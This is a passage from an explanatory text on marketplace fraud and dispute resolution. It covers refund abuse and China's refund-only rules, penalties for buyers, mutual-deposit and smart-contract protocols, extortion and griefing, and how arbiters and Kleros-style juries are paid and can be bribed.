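Buyers who pay by card can also seek a refund through a chargeback, in which the buyer asks the bank that issued her card to reverse the payment, for example because the goods never came. The seller then has to prove otherwise. The buyer can request a chargeback weeks after the marketplace has released the money from escrow, so it can undo a correct decision by the marketplace. A false chargeback costs the seller more than a false refund claim because payment companies usually charge the seller a fee for each dispute. If the fee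 is $15, a seller who shipped the item loses $20 instead of making $10, and needs three honest sales to make up the difference.

Return abuse needs a different remedy because the buyer does send something back. In 2019, eBay let its Top Rated Sellers in the United States deduct up to 50% from the refund when an item came back opened, used or damaged. On the $15 item, a buyer who wanted a week's free use could lose $7.50. But a seller who may make deductions can also invent the damage and keep the $7.50. It makes sense to give this power only to sellers with a badge, since they have a status to lose. eBay also supports those sellers against false "not as described" claims. Under the *Seller protections* on its Canadian site, it promises them up to $8 towards return postage and the removal of the buyer's negative feedback.

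### Refunds without returns in China

Return postage can cost more than a cheap item is worth. Amazon has long let some customers keep such items and still get a refund. Chinese marketplaces extended this "refund-only" practice much further, at their merchants' expense.

The discount marketplace Pinduoduo began offering refunds without returns in 2021. The policy first covered perishable goods, then spread to every category, and was normal across the industry by 2023, according to TechNode's *China's e-commerce giants dial back no-return refunds amid merchant backlash* (2025). Nikkei Asia's *China's e-commerce industry pushes back on "no-return" refunds* reports that Pinduoduo had a reputation for shoddy goods and wanted customers to buy without worrying. Taobao, JD.com, Douyin and Kuaishou adopted similar rules as Pinduoduo took customers from older rivals. The marketplace could grant a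 refund without the merchant's agreement. Several merchants told Nikkei Asia that Pinduoduo watched their chats with customers and refunded buyers immediately if it judged the merchant's replies impolite.

Refunds without returns punish sellers of bad goods, but they also give up the screening that returns provide, because a buyer can keep a good item and still get the money back. Groups on Chinese social media charged $4 to $40 for lessons in getting these refunds on good items, including how to word a complaint and how to handle a check-up call from customer service.

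One merchant in Zhejiang province sold identical makeup boxes on two sites and got more refund-only requests on Pinduoduo, where they amounted to about 5% of her sales. If all such requests were false and succeeded, a 5% rate would cost the seller in the running example 75 cents of his $10 profit. At a price of $7, it would cost him 35 cents of his $2 profit, so sellers with thin margins lose the largest share of their profit. In a survey of more than 2,000 sellers by the research group 100 EC, 8% reported refund-only claims on about 80% of their orders. Sellers with grievances may have been more likely to respond, and some may have sold poor goods.

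Merchants could appeal refunds made without their approval, but one makeup seller said each appeal took seven to ten days and usually failed. Others went to court. Chinese courts handled about 500 disputes over these refunds between 2021 and July 2024, 249 of them in 2023. One Taobao customer found a note in her parcel threatening to sue her for about 2,000 yuan ($280) if she took a refund without the seller's approval. A merchant who cared about only one parcel would have little reason to carry out this threat, but one who sends thousands has more reason to sue because the lawsuits may deter other buyers.

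Taobao changed course first, in August 2024, when it gave merchants with high ratings more room to negotiate and began using a model to identify "abnormal consumers" who claimed too often. A few months later it said it was blocking more than 400,000 unreasonable refund-only claims a day and had paid over 300 million yuan ($42 million) to merchants who appealed successfully.

In April 2025, officials told the marketplaces to stop initiating refunds without returns by July, after which only merchants could do so, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chinese E-Commerce Platforms to End Refund-Without-Returns* (2025), which cites Reuters. Also in April, Taobao, JD.com, Pinduoduo, Douyin and Kuaishou all released revised rules for public comment, according to Caixin's *E-Commerce Giants' Refund U-Turn* (2025). *China's e-commerce giants revise consumer refund rules* (Fan, 2025) reports that under these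 rules merchants would handle refund requests after delivery, with less involvement from the marketplaces.

The 网络交易平台规则监督管理办法 (2025), or Measures for the Oversight of the Rules of Online Trading Platforms, have made the change binding since February 1, 2026. Issued by China's market and internet regulators, they forbid marketplaces to force merchants, openly or in disguise, to bear the cost of refunds without returns. A marketplace may still make it easier for one side to prove its case, but it must then identify and deal with people who abuse the easier rule. Merchants can still choose to offer refunds without returns, and the ban does not stop a marketplace from paying for them itself.

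Buyers now support false claims with AI-generated pictures, which cost almost nothing to produce. Xiao's *AI"图"谋不轨乱象频发* (Workers' Daily, August 2026) describes one case. A clothing seller agreed to refund a customer who said that a garment didn't fit, provided that she cut it up. In the photo she sent, the cuts were suspiciously regular and the garment's bow and pattern were missing. When the seller pointed this out, the customer withdrew her claim, but she applied again the next day and asked the marketplace to step in. It refunded her over the seller's refusal. According to a lawyer quoted in the article, uploading a picture often removes the data that could prove it false. In January 2026, Taobao and its sister site Tmall introduced a detector for such images, according to the OECD's *Taobao and Tmall Deploy AI to Combat Fraudulent Refunds with Fake Images* (2026).

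Pinduoduo has begun to pay merchants for refunds it should not have granted. According to the company's own November figures, reported in *拼多多商家售后服务体系再升级* (2026) on the Chinese financial news site Cnfol, it handles about a million merchant appeals a day and pays out more than 10 million yuan, or roughly 10 yuan ($1.40) per appeal. It also looks for suspicious claims instead of waiting for merchants to object, and some merchants say they got their money back the same day without supplying evidence.

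Paying for refunds itself gives the marketplace a reason to catch false claims. When merchants bore the cost, it could please buyers at the merchants' expense. But compensating both sides also encourages a new kind of fraud. A merchant and a friend could stage a $15 sale and ship an empty parcel. If the friend then claims a refund and the merchant claims compensation, together they gain $15, less any fees.

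### Penalties for buyers

A false claim is harder to deter than a dishonest seller in the same sale because the buyer stands to gain $15, so the condition for her is (*d* − *q*) × *F* > 15. The usual penalty is a ban from the site. If she gains $10 from one purchase a month and interest is 1% a month, her future purchases are worth $1,000, and a 2% chance of a ban is enough to deter her. But if she can buy the same things elsewhere for $1 more, a ban costs her only $100, and the chance has to exceed 15%. If she can open a new account in a few minutes, a ban costs her almost nothing. The lawyer in the Workers' Daily article made the same complaint about Chinese marketplaces, which often do no more than close the account.

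Eachnet had a way to deal with this problem twenty years earlier. It checked each trader's government identity card, so a banned user could not easily return. According to Cai and colleagues, anyone who made a seriously false or malicious complaint received a public warning, just as a cheating seller did, and three warnings led to expulsion. Pinduoduo also increases its penalties in steps, first flagging the account as a risk, then lowering its credit standing, and then restricting what the user may do.

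Counting claims lets a marketplace punish liars without proving that any particular claim was false. Suppose it acts against anyone who claims a refund on three or more of 20 purchases. If 1% of purchases go wrong, as the eBay dispute figures suggest, only about one honest buyer in a thousand will reach the limit by bad luck. If 10% go wrong, as in the escrow example, nearly a third will. This limit therefore suits reliable goods and couriers, and it needs to be higher for goods that often spoil or break, such as fresh fruit or glassware. It also can't eliminate fraud, because a careful cheat can make two false claims in every 20 purchases and gain $30, which costs sellers an average of $1.50 per sale.

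Any such rule will catch some honest customers, so a marketplace's appeals process affects the false-penalty rate. The Chinese measures require marketplaces to tell buyers and merchants why they are being penalized and to give them an easy way to appeal. If software alone decides an appeal, the person can insist that a human decide it.

The police occasionally punish buyers when marketplaces can't impose a large enough penalty. In November 2025, a buyer in China used AI to fake a video of dead crabs and obtained a refund of 195 yuan, about $27. The seller noticed that the numbers of male and female crabs differed between the buyer's pictures and videos. Police recovered the money and detained the buyer for eight days, China Daily (2025) reported. Workers' Daily described a man in Hunan province who faked pictures of rotten durians and other expensive fruit, collected more than 100 refunds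 worth over 16,000 yuan, and resold the fruit. A court convicted him of fraud. Few buyers will face such a penalty, and both sellers of fake evidence and ordinary opportunists know this. Deterring the rest depends on whether the marketplace can recognize the same person when they come back.

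## Deposits posted by both buyer and seller

Escrow and refunds need a middleman to hold the money and judge complaints, and the middleman charges a fee. In *Irrationality, Extortion, or Trusted Third-parties*, Goharshady (2021) put Amazon's fee at 6% to 25% of the price. A middleman can also favor one side or, in an anonymous market, disappear with the money. Some developers of digital currencies therefore looked for a way to let buyers and sellers guarantee each other. The buyer and seller each lock up money that neither can recover unless the trade succeeds.

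In 2014, David Zimbeck released BitHalo, a program that lets a buyer and a seller both post deposits in bitcoin, and he later used the same method in an online marketplace called BitBay. The two traders pay equal deposits into a shared account that opens only with both their keys, and they choose the amount and the deadline themselves, according to CoinDesk's *BitHalo*. If both confirm that the trade went well, each gets the deposit back. If the deadline passes first, neither gets it back, as SiliconANGLE's *BitHalo* (2014) reported. The project's web page, Halo's *Smart Contracts & Decentralized Markets!*, advertised that fraud was "now impossible".

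Suppose the buyer and seller in our sale each deposit $20, and the buyer pays the $15 price first. If the seller ships nothing and the buyer refuses to confirm, he keeps the $15 but loses his deposit, so he ends up $5 worse off instead of earning $10 honestly. If the seller ships first and the buyer doesn't pay, she saves $15 but loses her $20 deposit. Any deposit above $15 deters both of them, provided that the victim refuses to confirm.

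But refusing also costs the victim $20. A buyer whose parcel never came has already lost $15, and she can recover her deposit by falsely confirming delivery. If she cares only about money, she will confirm, and a seller who expects this will ship nothing. Her threat to refuse isn't credible, like the threat of the $40 legal claim over a $15 parcel. The deposits work only if victims will pay to punish a cheat, or if something other than the victim's word determines who loses a deposit.

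### Letting a program check the goods

*Solving the Buyer and Seller's Dilemma* (Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari, 2018) describes a protocol for selling a digital file in which a program settles complaints. The program is a smart contract, which holds and pays out money by fixed rules. It runs on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together, so neither trader can alter the program or take the money out early.

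The contract recognizes the right file by its fingerprint, or hash, a short string that anyone can compute from the file. Changing even one letter of the file changes the string, and nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same one. Both traders know the fingerprint in advance. The sale then has five steps:

1. The seller publishes the contract with the price, the fingerprint and a number identifying this sale, and pays in his deposit.
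2. The buyer pays in the price and her own deposit.
3. The seller encodes the file and the sale number with his private key, which proves that they came from him. He encrypts the result so that only the buyer can open it, and sends it to her directly.
4. The buyer decrypts the file and computes its fingerprint. If it matches, she accepts. If it doesn't, she complains and submits the seller's encoded message as evidence.
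5. If she accepted, the contract pays the seller and returns both deposits. If she complained, it checks the evidence. When the file is wrong, it refunds her and slashes the seller's deposit, meaning that it confiscates or destroys the money. When the file is right, it pays the seller and slashes her deposit.

A seller can also send random characters that don't decode to anything. The buyer can't prove that he sent them, because she could have typed them herself. If she submits them, the contract slashes both deposits and the payment. If she never responds, all the money stays locked forever, so each party loses the same amount either way.

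Here are the gains and losses when the buyer and seller each deposit $3 and the buyer purchases a file for $15 that he values at $25. Sending a copy costs the seller nothing.

| Seller sends | Buyer | Seller's result | Buyer's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right file | accepts | +$15 | +$10 |
| Right file | complains with his message | +$15 | +$7 |
| Right file | submits garbage or never responds | −$3 | +$7 |
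| Wrong file | complains with his message | −$3 | $0 |
| Garbage | submits the garbage | −$3 | −$18 |

We can reason backwards from the buyer's decision. If she has the right file, accepting earns her $3 more than any other choice. If she has the wrong file, complaining gets all her money back. So the seller expects to earn $15 if he sends the right file and to lose $3 if he sends anything else, and he sends the right one. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari concluded that honest trade is the only subgame perfect equilibrium, however small the deposits.

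But their list of the buyer's moves leaves out the option of accepting garbage. A selfish buyer who receives garbage will accept it, because she then loses $15 instead of $18. The seller collects $15 without sending the file, which is as much as he earns by sending it, and more if sending it costs him anything. Raising the deposits makes this worse, because the buyer recovers more by accepting.

### Delivery in pieces

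*FileBounty* (Janin, Qin and colleagues, 2020) closes this gap with a protocol in which the seller delivers the file in pieces and the buyer checks each one as it arrives.

This is possible because a computer calculates a common kind of fingerprint by going through the file block by block, combining each block with a running result. The last running result is the fingerprint. The seller sends the end of the file first, along with the running result from just before that piece. The buyer combines the two and checks that she gets the known fingerprint. If she does, both must be genuine, and she can check the next piece back against that running result. She signs a receipt for each piece. With the final receipt, the seller can collect the price, and both deposits return to their owners.

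If the buyer reports a missing piece, the seller has 24 hours to prove that he owns it, either by submitting its last 64 bytes to the contract or by supplying a cryptographic proof that reveals nothing about its contents. If he can't, he loses his deposit. If he can, the contract still can't determine whether he sent the piece, so both traders lose their deposits and the contract divides the price according to how many pieces the buyer received.

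One rule closes the gap by letting the seller accuse the buyer of signing for a piece she never received. If she can't prove that she has it, he takes the price and both deposits. With deposits of $15, a false receipt would cost her $30, so a selfish buyer never signs one. A seller therefore can't get paid by sending nothing and waiting for her to give in.

Janin and colleagues proved that deposits equal to the price are enough to make honesty a subgame perfect equilibrium, no matter how the file's value is spread over its pieces. The buyer is most tempted to cheat when the first piece contains everything she wants. If she stops there, she saves at most the $15 price and loses her $15 deposit. The seller is most tempted when he has been paid for nearly every piece and the last one holds all the value. If he withholds it, he keeps the file to himself, but his $15 deposit is again enough because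 he wouldn't have agreed to sell for $15 if keeping the file were worth more to him.

A buyer can also collect parts of a $15 file from several sellers at once. If ten sellers each supply a tenth and every part is equally useful, each needs a deposit of $1.50. If any one part may hold all the value, each seller needs to deposit the full $15, for a total of $150.

Both protocols depend on the buyer knowing the correct fingerprint. Janin and colleagues assume that she gets it from a source that doesn't collude with the seller, such as a file-sharing website. So the buyer still has to trust an outsider, although this one never handles the money. A drawing that the seller hasn't made yet also has no fingerprint, and the buyer can't judge a file's quality from its fingerprint.

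Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari suggested selling physical goods in a locked box, with the digital key traded as the file, but someone would have to check that the item was in the box. Disputes over ordinary parcels need some kind of judge. Both protocols also start from an agreed price, so they do nothing about sellers who hold out for more.

### Paying to hurt the other side

The proofs assume that nobody will give up money just to make someone else lose money. Such an attack is called griefing, and we can measure it by how much the victim loses for each dollar the attacker gives up. In the 2018 protocol, a seller who sends garbage loses his deposit, while a buyer who honestly reports it loses her deposit and the $15 price.

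| Deposit on each side | Seller loses | Buyer loses | Her loss per dollar of his |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | $3 | $18 | $6.00 |
| $15 | $15 | $30 | $2.00 |
| $150 | $150 | $165 | $1.10 |

These losses are relative to not trading. A seller who has the file also gives up his $15 profit, but an attacker doesn't need the file, because he can copy its fingerprint from anywhere. A rival who wants to frighten buyers away from a marketplace could do a lot of damage with $3 deposits.

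The buyer can do the same after an honest delivery. If she submits garbage instead of accepting, she gives up her $3 deposit and keeps the file, and the seller loses his deposit and the $15 she owed him.

Larger deposits make an attack more expensive, but they also increase the damage, and traders must have the money up front. Even with unequal deposits, at least one trader can always do more harm than they suffer. If the seller deposits $15 and the buyer $3, the seller has to give up $15 to cost the buyer $18, but the buyer can give up $3 to cost the seller $30. An attack costs the attacker more than the victim only if the attacker's deposit exceeds the victim's by more than the price, which can't be true of both traders at once.

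FileBounty protects buyers from sellers who don't have the file, because those sellers can't prove that they own a piece. It gives buyers less protection from sellers who do have it. Suppose the seller delivers nine pieces out of ten, withholds the last, and proves that he owns it when the buyer complains. He receives $13.50 for the nine pieces and loses his $15 deposit, so he is $1.50 worse off than if he had never traded. If the file is useless without its last piece, the buyer loses the $13.50 she paid and her $15 deposit, or $28.50 in all. A selfish seller wouldn't do this, because he would give up the profit from an honest sale, but a spiteful one might.

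### Pay me extra, or we both lose

The same power to destroy both sides' money makes extortion possible. Bitmarkets, a marketplace program by Steve Dekorte, required each side to post a deposit equal to the price and also locked up the buyer's payment, so our $15 sale would tie up $30 of the buyer's money and $15 of the seller's. Before shipping, the seller could demand another $5 from the buyer and threaten to abandon the sale if she refused.

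If the seller is selfish and will never trade again, his threat to walk away is not credible. Once the buyer has refused to pay, he can ship and earn $10 or walk away and lose $15, so he ships. Janin and colleagues used this argument to dismiss blackmail. They added that a victim should also refuse because paying once invites another demand at the next step.

The argument fails if the victim isn't sure the extortionist is bluffing. If she gives in and he ships, she gains $5. If she refuses, she gains $10 when he is bluffing and loses $30 when he isn't. Paying is better for her if she thinks there is more than a 12.5% chance that he means it. With $3 deposits she would lose only $18, and the threshold rises to about 18%. Larger deposits therefore make it more expensive for an extortionist to carry out his threat, but they also make a worried victim more willing to pay.

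Repeated sales can make the threat credible. Carrying it out costs the seller $25, because he loses $15 instead of earning $10. That is worthwhile if it persuades more than five later buyers to pay him $5 each. But buyers who know his history can avoid him, so he needs victims who learn of it only after they have locked up their money.

Commitment is more dangerous because it works on a single sale between strangers. Goharshady studied a common contract for physical goods in which each trader declares whether the item arrived. If they agree, the contract pays out accordingly, and if they disagree, it destroys all the money it holds. Its designers assumed the traders declare at the same time, but on a blockchain one declaration comes first and everyone can see it. A seller who has shipped nothing can declare that the item arrived. The buyer then loses $15 if she agrees and $30 if she tells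 the truth. A buyer who has the item can do the same to the seller by declaring first that it never came. The seller then loses the $5 he spent on shipping if he agrees and $20 if he tells the truth.

Requiring both sides to submit sealed declarations doesn't prevent extortion, because a seller who threatens the buyer wants her to know what he declared. He can send her the key to his sealed answer. If the contract penalizes sharing the key, he can instead lock $150 in another smart contract that returns the money only if his answer was "delivered". The buyer can read that contract, so she doesn't have to trust him.

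Goharshady extended this to a general theorem that any two-party contract for selling a physical good lets the seller extort a selfish buyer, as long as the blockchain can run arbitrary programs. To stop a buyer from denying a real delivery, the contract must make a denial cost her more than the price. The contract can't verify delivery, so an honest denial costs her just as much. The seller then only has to convince her that he won't back down, which he does with two extra contracts. In the first, he forfeits a deposit if he ever admits that he didn't deliver. The second pays the buyer if he acts differently in the first contract and the sale contract. In our sale, the extra deposits are $61 and $123. He gets both back, so he can steal $15 for little more than the fees, though he can't use the deposits in the meantime.

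The theorem leaves two options, bringing in a third party or relying on victims who would rather lose money than let a cheat win. Dekorte chose the second, writing in his *White Paper* that deposits should be small enough for people to accept losing them to punish bad actors. He cited experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to split a sum of money and many people reject unfair offers, even though rejection leaves both players with nothing.

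A seller who ships nothing and declares first gains $15 if the buyer gives in and loses $15 if she punishes him, while honest trade earns him $10. Honest trade therefore earns him more on average if more than one buyer in six would punish him. With $3 deposits, the share needed rises to about 28%, but punishing costs each buyer only $3 instead of $15, so more of them should be willing. This makes the design more plausible for small purchases than the theorem suggests. Relying on these buyers is risky, though, because a person who will destroy $15 out of anger at a real cheat may also do it over a misunderstanding.

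Dekorte thought this approach would not suit cars, which would require too large a deposit, or urgent medical supplies, where the harm from a failed delivery would far exceed the price. He also excluded professional services, because a client may be unable to judge the work.

### How marketplaces changed their rules

Manfred Karrer, a developer of Bisq, a decentralized exchange where people trade bitcoin for ordinary money, wrote in *Proposal for new trade protocol without the need for arbitrators* (2018) that Bitmarkets never took off. Bisq's own rules have changed largely because of the problems above.

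Bisq's developers first planned to lock the money with two keys, one for each trader. They dropped the plan because they feared blackmail, which Karrer illustrated with a sale of one bitcoin for $6,000. The buyer locks up a deposit of 0.1 bitcoin, and the seller locks up the same deposit plus the bitcoin he is selling. Before the buyer sends the $6,000, he has $600 at risk and the seller has $6,600. The buyer can propose that they split the locked money equally, which would give him $3,000 that isn't his. After the buyer has paid, the seller has his $6,000 and risks only his deposit, while the buyer could lose $6,600, so the seller can propose the equal split.

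No choice of deposits removes the imbalance at both moments, because the $6,000 moves between them. Karrer thought only deposits much larger than the trade would help, and he doubted anyone would lock up 100 bitcoins to trade one. A blackmailer who proposes a new split doesn't need the victim's trust, because the split takes effect as soon as both have signed it. A demand for a separate payment is weaker, since the blackmailer could take the money and still refuse to cooperate.

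Bisq therefore launched in 2016 with an arbitrator who held a third key. Any two keys could release the money, so a trader and the arbitrator could settle a dispute without the other trader. This brought back the dangers of a middleman. According to Bisq's own history of its protocols, a dishonest arbitrator could trade under another name and then rule in his own favor, and a hacker who took over an arbitrator's computer could have stolen the money from many trades at once.

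In 2019, Bisq returned to two keys but changed what happens when the traders can't agree. Before the trade starts, both sign a fallback payment that sends all the locked money to Bisq's collective treasury. After 10 or 20 days, either trader can trigger that payment. An arbitrator then investigates, and the winner can claim compensation from the stakeholders who run the exchange. In the original proposal, Karrer suggested repaying about 90% of the loss, so that traders couldn't profit by staging disputes with themselves.

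The fallback payment greatly weakens blackmail. At 90% compensation, the seller in Karrer's example would lose about $660 by refusing to split the money, so he has no reason to give up $3,000 by agreeing. The blackmailer loses his deposit and can't use the rest of the money as leverage. In Goharshady's terms, Bisq avoided the problem by bringing in third parties, but these arbitrators no longer hold a key to anyone's money.

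Other developers have continued to use deposits that both sides can lose. Bitcoin Magazine reported that the marketplace Particl adopted them under the name "mutually assured destruction". Bitcoin Optech (2024) described John Law's proposal for very small payments, in which either party can destroy a shared bond at any time.

Karrer's blackmail figures were hypothetical, and real fraud on Bisq seems to have been rare. He wrote in 2018 that nearly all the cases its arbitrators handled came from software faults, bank problems and users' mistakes, and that he could recall at most one or two real disputes. But arbitrators held a key at the time, so we can't infer from this how people behave when two deposits are the only protection.

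The abuse that the arbitrators did see came from buyers who abandoned trades after the price of bitcoin fell. A deposit large enough to prevent theft can still be too small to prevent this. In the $6,000 example, a buyer with a deposit of 0.1 bitcoin loses less by forfeiting it than by completing the trade once the price drops below about $5,455. Bisq already required larger deposits from buyers for this reason, and Karrer wanted to raise them further. In a later discussion, Bisq contributors suggested linking deposits to price volatility and blocking the bank accounts of people who abandoned trades.

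## Who decides a dispute: arbiters, wagers and juries

A program can check a file against its fingerprint, but someone has to judge whether a parcel arrived, and that person will sometimes be wrong. If an arbiter examined every $15 sale and got 40% of them wrong, any fine large enough to deter cheating would take an honest seller's whole profit.

The same poor arbiter can support honest trade if he hears only the cases that both sides are willing to bet on. *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (Schwartzbach, 2020) works out how large the bets must be.

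### Betting on the arbiter

The buyer pays $15 into a smart contract, and the seller ships the item. If nothing arrives, the buyer can dispute the sale by adding a bet. The seller can either give up, and the buyer gets her payment and bet back, or match the bet. If he matches it, both submit evidence and the arbiter picks a winner, who receives the $15 and gets their own bet back. The arbiter keeps the loser's bet as pay.

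Let *b* be the bet and γ the arbiter's error rate, the probability that he rules for the liar. As before, we start from the last decision.

- An honest seller who faces a false complaint gets nothing if he gives up. If he fights, he wins $15 with probability 1 − γ and loses *b* with probability γ. He fights if *b* < 15(1 − γ)/γ.
- A seller who sent nothing wins $15 with probability γ and loses *b* otherwise. He gives up if *b* > 15γ/(1 − γ).
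- A buyer who has the item keeps it whatever the arbiter decides. If she complains anyway and the seller fights, she gains $15 with probability γ and loses *b* otherwise, so the bet that deters a cheating seller also deters her. (Schwartzbach's formula for this buyer leaves out the value of the item when she loses, but correcting it doesn't change his result.)

Honesty is therefore the only subgame perfect equilibrium if

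15γ/(1 − γ) < *b* < 15(1 − γ)/γ.

| Arbiter's error rate | Bet must exceed | Bet must stay below | Average cost of lying with a $15 bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.67 | $135.00 | $12.00 |
| 20% | $3.75 | $60.00 | $9.00 |
| 40% | $10.00 | $22.50 | $3.00 |
| 50% | $15.00 | $15.00 | $0 |

The two limits on the bet meet when the arbiter errs half the time, so a bet can work only if the arbiter errs less often than that. A bet equal to the price works at every error rate below 50%.

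In this equilibrium, buyers who received the item don't complain and sellers who cheated don't contest complaints, so the arbiter never hears a case. An honest seller therefore keeps his full $10 even if the arbiter would wrongly rule against him 40% of the time. The buyer's bet deters false complaints, which a fine on sellers can't do.

An arbiter who too often believes one side's lies can't make up for it by being strict with the other. Suppose he believes 60% of lying buyers but never believes a lying seller. An honest seller then fights only if the bet is below $10, while a lying buyer gives up only if it is above $22.50, so no bet can both keep the honest seller in the dispute and deter the lying buyer.

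Schwartzbach also assumed that every parcel an honest seller sends arrives. Suppose instead that 10% go missing, the arbiter errs 20% of the time, and the bet is $15. A seller who receives a complaint can't tell whether it is true. Fighting a true complaint costs him $9 on average, and fighting a false one earns him $9. If all buyers were honest, he would always give up, so buyers could safely lie. In equilibrium, he fights 62.5% of complaints, which is just enough to make lying unprofitable, and half of all complaints are false. Buyers dispute about a fifth of sales, and his average profit is $7, compared with $8.50 if all buyers were honest.

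The cost of taking part is another problem for small sales. If fees and the work of gathering evidence cost an honest seller $3, he gains nothing on average by fighting a $15 bet before an arbiter who errs 40% of the time, so buyers who foresee this can lie.

### What happens to the bets

Schwartzbach examined two other ways to settle the bets. In one, the winner takes the loser's bet. An honest seller is then willing to enter a dispute however large the bet is, so the bet has no upper limit. But a liar who fools the arbiter also wins more, so the lower limit rises to 15γ/(1 − 2γ), which is $5 at a 20% error rate and $30 at 40%. The designer can make lying as expensive as he likes by raising the bets. However, the loser's bet no longer goes to the arbiter, so someone else must pay him.

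In the other version, the contract keeps both bets whoever wins. For a $15 sale, the bet must then be between 15γ and 15(1 − γ) dollars, where γ is the arbiter's error rate. At a 20% error rate, that is between $3 and $12. A bet of $7.50, half the price, works whenever the arbiter errs less than half the time, so traders tie up less money. But an honest trader forced into arbitration by a liar loses $7.50 even if she wins.

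Neither version works if the arbiter errs at least half the time. Schwartzbach proved that no combination of prizes and losses would work in that case, because a liar has at least as good a chance of winning as an honest trader.

A coin toss can replace an arbiter who is right exactly 50% of the time. With bets of exactly $15, traders neither gain nor lose on average by lying, so the bets wouldn't deter a trader with a grudge. Schwartzbach suggested a toss that neither side can rig. The seller submits a sealed 0 or 1, the buyer openly names a 0 or 1, and the seller then opens his. The seller wins if the two differ and loses if they match or if he refuses to open his. The toss's main advantage is that traders can stay anonymous, since they submit no evidence.

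### Jurors who profit by agreeing

Arbiters have to read the evidence to decide disputes more accurately than a coin toss. Jurors who are drawn at random and paid a flat fee have no reason to read it. Kleros, a dispute service on the Ethereum blockchain, instead pays jurors for agreeing with one another. It opened in 2019, and *Towards a Privacy-Preserving Dispute Resolution Protocol on Ethereum* (Gangemi and Manzano Kharman, 2023) reports that it had settled more than 1,500 disputes.

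Both parties to a Kleros dispute pay a fee, and a party who refuses loses automatically. Jurors stake Kleros's own token in a specialised court. The program draws them at random, with chances proportional to their stakes, so a juror with a large stake can get several votes in one case. Jurors submit sealed votes and then reveal them, and the side with the most votes wins. The winner gets the fee back, and the loser's fee pays the jurors. Jurors in the majority also receive part of the minority's stakes. Each appeal goes to a panel of twice the previous size plus one, so a panel of 3 is followed by panels of 7, 15 and 31.

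The theory behind these payments is that the truth is a Schelling point, the answer people choose when they must match one another without communicating. In Schwartzbach's example, two people see four squares, one of them black, and earn a reward only if they pick the same one. Both should pick the black square because it stands out. In a dispute, a juror who expects the others to read the evidence and vote honestly does best by doing the same.

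But the payment, like those in peer prediction, rewards a juror for matching the others, whether or not they are right. Suppose he earns $5 for voting with the majority and loses $10 for voting against it. The parcel's recorded weight convinces him that the seller sent an empty box, but he thinks there is a 70% chance that the other jurors will trust the courier's "delivered" scan. Voting for the seller earns him 50 cents on average, and voting for the buyer loses him $5.50. If the others reason the same way, they will all vote for the seller even though they believe the box was empty.

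Adding jurors makes a correct verdict more likely only if each juror is right more than half the time and they don't all make the same mistakes. Schuh (2026), in *Accord*, calculated that if each juror is right 55% of the time, the majority is right 57% of the time on a panel of 3 and 71% on a panel of 31. If each is right less than half the time, larger panels are wrong more often. If the same misleading photograph fools every juror, a panel of 31 is little better than a single juror.

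Even a mediocre panel may be accurate enough for Schwartzbach's contract. Three independent jurors who are each right 60% of the time reach the right verdict about 65% of the time, so any bet between about $8 and $28 keeps the $15 sale honest. But it is unknown how accurate real jurors are. In 2020, Schwartzbach found no study of Kleros's error rate and called the idea that its jurors settle on the truth a conjecture.

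Juries are also expensive for small sales. Three jurors at $5 each cost $15, which a losing $15 bet just covers. An appeal to seven jurors would cost $35 in fees alone, so no selfish trader would appeal. Appeals to larger juries therefore protect only people with larger disputes.

### Paying jurors to do the work

Caragiannis and Schwartzbach (2022), in *Outsourcing Adjudication to Strategic Jurors*, asked which payments would make jurors study a case when they don't care who wins. In their model, a juror who makes no effort is right half the time. More effort makes well-informed jurors more accurate and misinformed ones less accurate. Jurors can compare their opinions on past cases with the verdicts, and one who usually disagrees with the majority may vote against his own opinion. The court pays each juror according to the share of votes that match his.

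They proved two discouraging results for every payment rule of this kind. First, making no effort is always an equilibrium, because if all the other jurors vote at random, either vote is equally likely to match the majority and studying the case earns nothing. Second, for every equilibrium in which the jury is likely to be right, there is another in which it is equally likely to be wrong, because the jurors work just as hard and earn the same money but vote for the opposite of what they found.

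Payments still matter because they determine how hard jurors work when they do work. In the paper's main example, one unit of effort raises a well-informed juror's accuracy from 50% to about 82%. If a unit costs him $1 and he expects to earn *Q* dollars more by voting for the truth than against it, the formulas imply that he makes no effort unless *Q* exceeds 2. Above that, he works until his accuracy is 1 − 1/*Q*, which is 75% when *Q* is 4, 90% when it is 10 and 95% when it is 20.

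Caragiannis and Schwartzbach simulated 100 such jurors who began with one unit of effort each and then responded to one another's votes for 50 rounds. When the court paid a flat reward to everyone in the majority, verdicts stayed mostly random until the reward reached about $2.50. Above that, verdicts abruptly became nearly always right if most jurors were well informed, and nearly always wrong if most were misinformed. A scheme closer to Kleros's, in which the majority shares a prize and the minority shares a loss, had a similar threshold at a total prize of about $60. Verdicts were also mostly random when jurors put in little effort at the start.

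They also calculated the lowest payments that would sustain a given level of accuracy, but some of these were too fragile to use. Payments designed to make 75% of jurors vote correctly barely changed when the vote was close, so jurors in a divided court put in less effort, which divided the court further, until nobody made any effort. A real court should therefore pay more than the theoretical minimum, but it can't easily tell how much more, since it doesn't know what payment would make the effort worthwhile to its jurors.

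The paper assumes that the court never learns the truth of any case. A court that does know some answers could mix those cases in with the real ones, much as Jurca and Faltings proposed comparing buyers' ratings with trusted reports. Jurors who couldn't tell the two apart would then lose money by guessing or by voting against their own findings.

### A bribe that costs nothing

A juror can show a briber the key that unseals his vote, so sealing votes does not stop bribery, just as sealing declarations does not stop extortion. Gangemi and Manzano Kharman warn that if voters can prove how they voted, a smart contract can buy their votes automatically.

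An ordinary bribe is expensive in a small case. With the payments above, a juror who sells his vote gives up $5 and loses $10, so buying two of three jurors costs at least $30, twice the price of the item. If the victim keeps appealing, the briber must buy a majority on each of the four panels, which takes 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30 jurors and at least $450.

A conditional bribe avoids this cost. Schuh credits the idea to Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, who described it in January 2015 as the "p + epsilon" attack. Here *p* is what the juror gives up by voting against the majority, and epsilon is a little extra. A seller who sent nothing promises $16 to any juror who votes for him and ends up in the minority. Here is what one juror on a panel of three receives, once the promise is in place:

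| His vote | Other two vote for the buyer | Other two vote for the seller |
|---|---|---|
| For the buyer | +$5 | −$10 |
| For the seller | −$10 + $16 = +$6 | +$5 |

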